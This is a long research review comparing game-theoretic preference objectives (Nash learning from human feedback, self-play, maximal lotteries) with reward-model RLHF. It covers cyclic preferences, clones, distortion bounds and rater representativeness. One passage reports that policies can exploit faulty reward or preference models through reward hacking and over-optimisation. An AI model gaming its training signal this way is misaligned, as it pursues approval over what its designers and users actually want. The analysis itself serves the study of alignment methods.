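# Do game-theoretic preference objectives solve alignment problems other than intransitive preferences?

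## How preference games work and what is claimed for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers as people would like. Raters compare pairs of responses. Usually, a second model learns from these comparisons to give each response a single score, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed replacing the score with a game. Two versions of the language model write rival responses to the same prompt, a model of human preference estimates which one people would choose, and training searches for a way of answering that no rival can beat.

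The established reason for using preference games is that preferences can be cyclic. A majority may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores for the three responses can reproduce that pattern. But cycles are only one reason a model can fail to match what people want, and the researchers who developed preference games have claimed that they also help with other problems.

### Reward-model RLHF

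Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule, π, that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lay out the usual procedure. Raters see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A reward model then assigns every response a number, the scalar reward r(x, y), and connects these numbers to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

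P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a gap of one point gives about 73 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The policy then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, μ)

Here μ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point, and τ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

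π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. As τ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward.

Scores always put responses in an order, but a population's preferences may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three people who each rank three responses consistently. When their preferences are pooled, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycles.

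### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, NLHF, that replaces the reward with a preference model. The model takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, together and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. These probabilities can form any pattern, including cycles, as long as P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one.

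Averaging over prompts, and over the responses that two policies write, gives the payoff of one policy against another:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y from π and y′ from π′

One player receives this amount and the opponent receives the remainder, so whatever one gains the other loses. The objective is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The goal is to find the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. Every policy scores one half against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that some policy guarantees at least one half against every opponent. When both players use such a policy, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium and the policy is called an equilibrium policy. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, described the same solution long before language models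 existed and call it the minimax winner, the von Neumann winner or the maximal lottery.

In practice a preference model is most reliable on responses like those it has seen, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

Pτ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, but the guarantee is weaker. The equilibrium policy is only guaranteed to at least tie any other policy after both are penalised for their distance from μ. Without the penalty, another policy may still beat it more than half the time.

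### A cycle with three responses

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two methods with three responses, A, B and C, and three groups of people. One group always prefers A to B, another always prefers B to C, and the third always prefers C to A. Each group is equally likely to choose either response in any other pair. The A-over-B group makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, for a small ε, and the other two groups make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

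Setting ε = 1/30 gives groups of 30, 35 and 35 percent. A then beats B with probability 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.675 for B over C and for C over A, so the majorities form a cycle. If raters see every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rate, which is 1/2 + ε/4 for B, 1/2 for C and 1/2 − ε/4 for A. These differences are tiny, but a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty always answers B, or always A if ε is below zero.

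| Response | Equilibrium probability | With ε = 1/30 | Reward maximiser, ε > 0 | Reward maximiser, ε < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 + ε/2 | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 1/3 + ε/2 | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 1/3 − ε | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The equilibrium is a mixture of the three responses, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each response appears in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. C appears least because A's lead over B is the narrowest. Against this mixture, every response wins exactly half the time, and the mixture hardly shifts when ε changes sign.

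Part of the contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the exponential formula above makes reward-model RLHF shift smoothly too, though more steeply as τ falls. The mixture also doesn't match the share of people who favour each response. Munos and colleagues describe each response as the one preferred by one of the groups, but A is the favourite of 30 percent of people and appears 35 percent of the time, while C is the favourite of 35 percent and appears 30 percent of the time. If the A-over-B group shrinks further, A becomes even more common. The equilibrium ensures that no other policy would win a majority against it, which doesn't require proportional representation.

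### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Training two competing policies side by side takes extra compute and tends to be unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players who start out identical and update in the same way stay identical. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them in pairs, and the policy updates using each response's share of wins as its reward. The average of the policies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. In Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, the policy instead plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy approaches the regularised equilibrium without averaging. Their proof covers policies that store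 a separate probability for every response, which a language model does not do.

It is doubtful how much of this survives in working systems. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. The policy writes five responses, a stronger teacher model adds another, and an annotator model rates all six from 0 to 6. Pairs with a large enough gap in rating become training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler technique that raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. Three rounds of this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the annotator and the judge, and every result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues state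 that the procedure does not inherit the equilibrium guarantees. It also gives each response a single rating, and such ratings cannot form a cycle, so its gains are weak evidence for anything that depends on the equilibrium.

Another weakness of self-play is that it trains the policy only against responses the policy already tends to write. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a standard iterative method needs exponentially many samples in 1/τ to get near the equilibrium. They address this by training a separate opponent to cover the poorly explored parts of the game.

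Other families change the game itself. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), one policy answers first and a follower receives that answer as input before it responds, which yields a model that can improve a draft. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and computes an equilibrium among a batch of sampled responses at inference time. Some versions have more than two players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies preference games to image-generating diffusion models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other instead of using self-play.

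### The claims that go beyond cycles

Most of the wider claims rest on theory. Munos and colleagues ran an experiment on summarising text, but they offer it as an illustration of the method, not as proof that it is superior.

Their broadest claim is that a preference model gives a richer picture of what people want, because it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences in the data. They add that the two objectives can disagree even where the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly. In their example, three responses have rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9, and a constraint forces the policy to give the worst response twice the probability of the best. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from mixing the worst and best responses. Always giving the middle response earns only 0.69 but beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The margin is small and the disagreement vanishes without the constraint,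 but a KL penalty can act as a soft constraint of the same kind. The picture is richer in only one respect, though, because a preference model records what share of people would choose y over y′, but not who they are or how much they care.

Munos and colleagues also expect preference models to depend less on how the data were sampled. When no set of rewards fits the preferences exactly, the Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the sample, so a different sample produces different rewards. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards rank A highest. By the same reasoning, if they compare only B with C and C with A, the rewards rank B highest. A perfect preference model would return the same probability for a given pair however often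 that pair came up, and developers could keep adding data to it between rounds of training instead of starting afresh. This holds only for pairs that the data cover, so in the example above a preference model would have to extrapolate to the missing comparison. Munos and colleagues accept that with finite data some dependence on sampling remains.

The most important claim for fairness is that the equilibrium serves a diverse population better. Swamy and colleagues imagine two options that each please half of the raters. A slight error in the reward model makes the policy choose one of them almost every time, which leaves half the population unsatisfied, whereas the equilibrium, they argue, never makes a significant portion of people consistently unhappy. Their own example does not support this. If the preference model makes an equally slight error and puts one option at 50.1 percent, that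 option becomes a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a majority vote, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy produces nothing else. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the unpenalised equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

They also argue that Condorcet winners are rare, so minority preferences will usually survive. In their model, each rater's ranking is partly random, and the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. The model may well fit a thousand similar phrasings of one answer. The result is less reassuring when a question has two or three substantive answers and a clear majority prefers one of them, which is where a minority has most to lose.

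Swamy and colleagues also claim that their method is robust to noisy preferences and to preferences that depend on a whole course of action rather than a sum of separate steps. They tested both claims on simulated control tasks. With noisy preferences, their method did about as well as a reward model, with the advantage of not needing one. Handling preferences over a whole course of action probably matters less for language models, since reward-model RLHF usually scores a complete response anyway.

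Finally, Munos and colleagues mention a "potential to avoid reward hacking", in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers intended. They give no experiment or theorem in support. Hosseini and colleagues reason that condensing preferences into one number could invite reward hacking. Yet their own guarantee weakens in proportion to the preference model's error, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-play without a penalty for leaving the reference policy is prone to over-optimisation, where the policy drifts towards responses that the preference model wrongly favours. Adding such penalties raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.5 to 35.4 percent. A policy can exploit a faulty preference model much as it exploits a faulty reward model, so on this evidence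 the claim by Munos and colleagues is at best unproven.

Alignment can fail in several ways. Developers may ask the wrong people for their preferences. Raters may misreport their preferences to steer the model or sabotage it. The judge model, which replaces raters as the source of preference labels during training, may have learned those preferences badly, and the rule that aggregates them may serve some people poorly. The trained model may change what its users want. People may also sincerely approve of false answers. A preference game changes the form of the judge and the aggregation rule, but like reward-model RLHF, it still learns from whatever raters report and optimizes for their approval.

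## What the equilibrium adds when preferences do not cycle

When majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores always puts the responses in the majority's order. A preference game can still add something, because the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by their average win rate instead. Most people may prefer another response to the one with the highest average.

### What a reward model ranks by

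Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain this with an idealised reward model. Suppose that developers know exactly what share of people prefer each response to every other, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that raters compare. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against responses from D:

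Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y′ from D

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 18th century proposed giving each candidate in an election one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

The Bradley–Terry rewards that fit best put the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. At the best fit, nudging a single reward up or down brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

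E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = Borda(y), with y′ from D

In other words, the average win rate that the rewards predict for y equals its actual average win rate. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

Ranking responses this way has some merit. Responses that many people find acceptable against many alternatives get high Borda scores, while those that provoke strong opposition get low ones. Critics complain that the rule favours bland compromises. A more serious problem for language models is that the score depends on D. That distribution reflects what the model happened to write and what developers chose to show raters, neither of which has much to do with what people prefer.

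### How extra copies change the winner

Suppose ten raters rank three answers to a question. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them A, C, B; three rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. Then A beats B by six votes to four, A beats C by six to four, and B beats C by seven to three. The majority preferences do not cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner.

If raters see every pair equally often, A also has the highest average win rate. Now suppose the language model has several ways of phrasing C, and raters are indifferent between them. The average win rates change as follows:

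| Versions of C in the sample | A | B | Each version of C | Highest reward | Equilibrium without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 35% | A | A |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% | A and B tie | A |
| 3 | 60% | 62.5% | 42.5% | B | A |

Nobody's preferences have changed. B gains on A because it beats C by a larger margin than A does, so each extra version of C helps B more. Sampling a single version of C three times as often as A or B has the same effect on the ranking.

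The choice between a majority favourite and a compromise shouldn't depend on how many times the model rephrased an answer that only one rater in ten likes best. One could still defend B on other grounds, since only two raters put it last and four put A last.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, checked that trained models can behave this way. They simulated a population in which two in five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Everyone ranks green just below red, so green acts as an inferior copy of red. In a vote between red and blue, blue wins by three to two. Adding green gives red one more Borda point from every voter, which puts red ahead with seven points to blue's six and green's two.

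The researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the options were red and blue, both reward-model RLHF and the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues produced a model that nearly always answered blue. When green was added, the reward-trained model answered red almost every time, while the self-play model still answered blue. This cleanly confirms the theory, but in a setting with one prompt and three one-word answers.

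### Condorcet and Smith consistency

A method is Condorcet consistent if it returns the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The preference game without a KL penalty has this property. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner beats every other policy more than half the time, so no other policy can be an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues proved a stronger property, Smith consistency, assuming that no pair of responses is exactly tied. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If three good answers beat one another in a cycle and all three beat a fourth, the Smith set contains only those three, and a Smith-consistent method never returns the fourth. When there are no cycles or ties, the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner.

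These guarantees do not depend much on the exact payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with a function Ψ of it. They prove that the game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

For a continuous Ψ, Smith consistency also requires that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which keeps the game symmetric. The log-odds function, log(t / (1 − t)), qualifies. When the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the log-odds of a comparison equal the difference between two rewards, so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. When the formula fails, the game still returns the Condorcet winner.

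How often Condorcet consistency matters depends on how common Condorcet winners are. Liu and colleagues expect them to be rare, but Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite evidence suggesting that most political elections have one. They also cite a simulation with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three alternatives and 59 percent with 50. A language model can write far more than 50 responses to a prompt, but many of them will be versions of the same few answers. If so, the case without cycles may be the usual one, and Condorcet consistency is a more important argument for the game than its handling of cycles.

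The game's advantage here is over the standard fit to individual choices, not over scalar rewards in general. Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it comes first however often each rival appears in the sample. Changing the loss function can also help. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss makes the rewards respect both unanimous preferences and consistent majority orderings.

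### Copies and paraphrases

In voting theory, two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Brandl and colleagues prove that cloning an option does not change any other option's probability in a maximal lottery, which is the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. The clones split the original option's probability as they would if they were the only options, so if most voters prefer one clone, it gets all of that probability.

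They also show that, given a few basic conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that both treats clones this way and satisfies population-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would each choose a particular lottery, the two groups together would choose it too. Borda's rule is population-consistent but mishandles clones, and no rule can have both properties without using weighted lotteries.

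Exact clones are easier to handle than approximate ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, and the responses within a cluster differ in wording, order or length. Developers can merge identical responses before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect, and people do not treat them as perfectly interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can change a maximal lottery no matter how close the approximation is.

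For example, suppose 51 percent of people prefer A to B, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. Now add A′, a paraphrase of A, and suppose 51 percent prefer B to A′ while 60 percent prefer A′ to A, perhaps because it reads more smoothly. The paraphrase creates a cycle, so the equilibrium policy again gives each response in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. That margin is 20 percentage points for B and 2 points each for A and A′, so B's share rises from 0 to 83 percent. If A′ had been an exact clone of A, 51 percent would have preferred it to B as well, and B's share would have stayed at zero.

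The jump occurs only if the two answers are nearly tied. If 60 percent preferred A to B, any close paraphrase of A would also beat B, and B would remain outside the Smith set. A KL penalty replaces the jump with a steep but continuous change, but it also makes the outcome depend on the reference policy, which may favour an answer partly because there are many ways to phrase it.

Some evidence suggests that approximate clones do less damage in practice than in the worst case. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies three voting rules that handle exact clones correctly. With four or more candidates, none of them is fully robust to approximate clones, however similar the clones are. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating competitions and small deliberative juries, the more similar two candidates were, the less likely removing one of them was to change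 the result. The paper does not study maximal lotteries, so this finding is only suggestive here.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia and colleagues proposed for reward models. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so ten paraphrases share roughly the weight of one answer. If preferences vary smoothly across the space, adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. The equilibrium lacks this guarantee. But someone has to decide how to measure similarity between responses, and a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty can still switch answers when two rewards are nearly equal.

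### How much average utility the equilibrium guarantees

Following the majority can serve people badly if the majority cares little and the minority cares a great deal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore judge methods by the average utility they deliver. In their model, each person has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses with probability

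P(person prefers y to y′) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′)))

The number β measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's choices. At β = 1, someone who finds one response perfect and the other worthless picks the better one 73 percent of the time. At β = 5, the figure is 99.3 percent. People may have entirely different utilities, but they share the same β.

The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium has a distortion of

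(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The paper abbreviates this to (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows. When each person provides a single comparison, no method can guarantee anything better. At β = 5 the full formula gives about 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only about 39 percent of the achievable average utility.

The table compares this with the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for reward-model RLHF. When there is no limit on how far the policy can move, the distortion of reward-model RLHF is at most the square of the expression above.

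| β | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | Utility guaranteed by the equilibrium | Utility guaranteed by reward-model RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the randomness in their choices contains information about how strongly they feel. The chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility when β is small, but when β is large, someone who slightly prefers a response chooses it nearly as often as someone who greatly prefers it.

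The proof that no method can do better uses this effect. Suppose a small minority gives one response, A, a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. At β = 5, a minority of about 2.5 percent is just large enough for A to tie with each of the others. The other responses also tie among themselves, so every comparison splits 50-50 and the data can't identify A. Yet A's average utility is about 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each alternative, a ratio of 2.53. If there are many responses, a guess will almost always miss A.

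The proof that the equilibrium achieves the bound is just as short. With L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, straight lines above and below the curve σ give, for any two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π′))

where U is average utility. The equilibrium policy at least ties every rival, including the policy π* that maximises average utility, even though nobody knows which policy that is. Setting π′ = π* makes the left-hand side at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above. The same argument works when a KL constraint limits both players to policies near the reference policy.

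### How much worse reward-model RLHF is

Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL constraint, the distortion of reward-model RLHF is at least (1 − o(1))β. For large β, this bound is about twice the distortion of the equilibrium. With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it can be unbounded if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

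A version of their example with β = 5 shows how this happens. Suppose 97 percent of people give response C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.2 and B a utility of 0. The other 3 percent give B a utility of 1 and both A and C a utility of 0. A has an average utility of 0.194 and B has 0.03, and 71 percent would choose A over B. Now suppose C appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as A or B. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B does so 3.6 percent of the time, mostly because of the 3 percent who prefer it, and A does so 3.2 percent of the time, so B receives the higher reward.

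If the reference policy almost never writes C, the constraint keeps the trained policy from moving to C. That leaves A and B, and the trained policy ends up writing B, which is worth less than a sixth as much as A on average. The game uses the direct comparison between A and B, which leads to A.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, narrows this result considerably. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later one traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference policy generates. It studies RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this method grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds the log ratio of the probabilities that the two response distributions give any response. When the distributions match, the distortion is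 proportional to β, as it is for the equilibrium, though the constant may be larger.

The game's theoretical advantage is large when the comparison data fit the reference policy badly and modest otherwise. The fit is close when raters compare responses from the model about to be trained, but it may be poor when a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses.

Gölz and colleagues also give a version of the game's guarantee for finite data, with an error term that grows when some responses rarely appear. If each person makes one comparison and all m responses are equally common, the error becomes small only once the number of comparisons exceeds roughly m². For 100 candidate responses, that is more than roughly 10,000 comparisons for a single prompt.

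### What the bound assumes

The distortion result assumes that raters report their preferences honestly, apart from random noise, that they are a representative sample of the people the model will serve, and that their utilities stay fixed whatever the model does. The method also needs the population's preference between every pair of responses, which in the theorem comes from unlimited comparisons. Finally, the utilities that drive people's choices have to reflect what is good for them. If people choose a flattering falsehood over an unwelcome truth, the falsehood counts as the better response in the theorem.

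The model also assumes that everyone has the same β, so it ignores that some raters may be more careless than others. It further assumes that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, which allows the theorem to add them up.

With a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues also limit their guarantee to comparisons with policies that are at least as close to the reference policy as the equilibrium is. A policy that stays very close to a poor reference policy can meet this standard and still be poor.

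Asking each person more questions could in principle improve on the bound. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed across the population. Developers could then maximise average utility directly. The extra comparisons don't help the preference game, because it uses only the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, the same lower bound applies to any method that is no more likely than random choice to pick a response that loses to every other. The unpenalised equilibrium never picks such a response, so the bound applies to it. Following majority preferences makes the game Condorcet consistent, but it also limits the average utility the game can guarantee.

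### What follows for trained models

The bound describes a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a tighter bound for populations that largely agree. This bound depends on how much utility people would gain, on average, if each got their own favourite response instead of the best shared policy. At β = 5, the equilibrium falls short of the best shared policy by at most about 1.53 times that gain. If the best shared policy gives an average utility of 0.85 and individual favourites would give 0.90, the equilibrium delivers at least 0.77, or 91 percent of the best shared policy's utility. For a factual question with one clearly best answer, the loss would be close to zero.

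Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, computed an equilibrium near a uniform starting mixture, and evaluated it on held-out ratings. They assumed that people always choose the option they rate higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Even so, the average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was 1.28. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas, and the corresponding figure was 1.36. These results suggest that the equilibrium can perform far better than its worst case, but they don't show that it outperforms a reward model, because the main comparisons did not include reward-model RLHF.

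The theorems concern an exact equilibrium over a fixed list of responses to one prompt. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts and at best approximates this equilibrium. Small departures do limited harm, because the bound on utility weakens gradually as the policy becomes easier to beat. But practical methods often replace the game with something simpler and lose its guarantees, as the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization does. A higher win rate from such a method is not evidence that the model is Condorcet consistent or achieves the distortion bound. Testing for these properties would require enough comparisons per prompt to identify the majority's choice, and a measure of utility other than the comparisons used in training.

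## Whose preferences enter the game

Developers estimate the payoffs of a preference game from the judgments of the raters they recruit. A group of users can therefore lose out because the rater pool includes too few of them, or because the equilibrium doesn't reflect their preferences even when the pool includes plenty. Replacing a scalar reward with a game doesn't help people whose preferences were never collected. It may help a minority within the pool, depending on which responses majorities prefer in pairwise comparisons.

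### Who the raters are

Early preference data came from very few people. The table compares three public datasets: HH, Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons; PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024); and Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
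|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per rater | about 1,470 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links each comparison to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

If every comparison counts equally in training, the average HH rater has nearly 1 percent of the total influence. Because the HH dataset does not record who made which comparison, nobody can check whether different kinds of raters disagreed.

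PRISM allows that check. In late 2023, paid online workers born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the responses. The models' rankings changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best. Some of it may reflect what people chose to talk about. But participants still disagreed when they asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

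Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, picked the model each sample rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller samples more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US data, 100 men made a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the representative sample. A sample of 100 white participants did slightly better than the representative one for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, so a good average result can hide a worse one for a minority. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45 percent of the Americans who saw it alongside a few others.

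PRISM over-represents white, Western and educated people, and all its participants speak English. Zhang and colleagues ran a larger survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three responses were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The two main scales come from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

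In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, though many people scored away from it in every direction. The models were far more alike. When 21 of them answered in English, nearly all their scores were secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41 percent of the participants' scores. The main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, so it may overstate how many people the models' usual answers fail to satisfy.

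### What raters can choose from

Recruiting a broader pool of raters achieves little if they all choose between similar responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, the raters' comparisons can't show that some of them would have preferred it.

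When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time, and at least one emphasised security 30 percent of the time. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

The researchers tested whether this matters for training. They paired prompts from PRISM with different sets of candidate responses, and a judge model always picked the response closer to a chosen value, such as traditionalism. When the candidates were written independently, fine-tuned models beat the original model on that value about as often as chance, even with candidates from 21 different models. When a single model wrote deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether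 a model can learn the judge's preference, not whether real traditionalists would like the responses.

None of the tested methods solves for an equilibrium, but the problem should carry over to preference games because self-play samples candidates from the current policy, and a KL penalty discourages moving towards responses the reference policy almost never generates.

### What happens to a 49 percent minority

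Now suppose the pool is perfect. A prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a share p of people prefers A. Whatever the opponent does, answering A wins more often than answering B by exactly p − 1/2. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy therefore answers A every time as soon as p exceeds one half. With a penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (μ(A) / μ(B)) · exp((p − 1/2) / τ)

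The table shows how often the policy answers A when the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

| Share who prefer A | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 60% | 59.9% | 73.1% | 99.995% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 73.1% | 92.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 98.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |

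At τ = 0.25, the policy comes close to matching the population when the majority is narrow, but this depends entirely on the reference policy being evenly split. If the reference policy writes A only 10 percent of the time, then at τ = 0.1 the trained policy writes A 10.9 percent of the time, although 51 percent of people prefer it. The penalty preserves what the model already tended to write, whether or not the minority wants it. Because different models give such similar default answers, the penalty could just as easily preserve a bias that most people dislike.

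Reward-model RLHF behaves in much the same way. With 51 percent preferring A, the fitted rewards differ by about 0.04, four times the gap of 0.01 in the game, so at τ = 0.1 the trained policy answers A 59.9 percent of the time. The game favors the majority's answer less strongly at the same penalty, but in a close contest it gives roughly the same policy as reward-model RLHF with a penalty four times as large. Developers choose the penalty for each method, so they can offset this difference.

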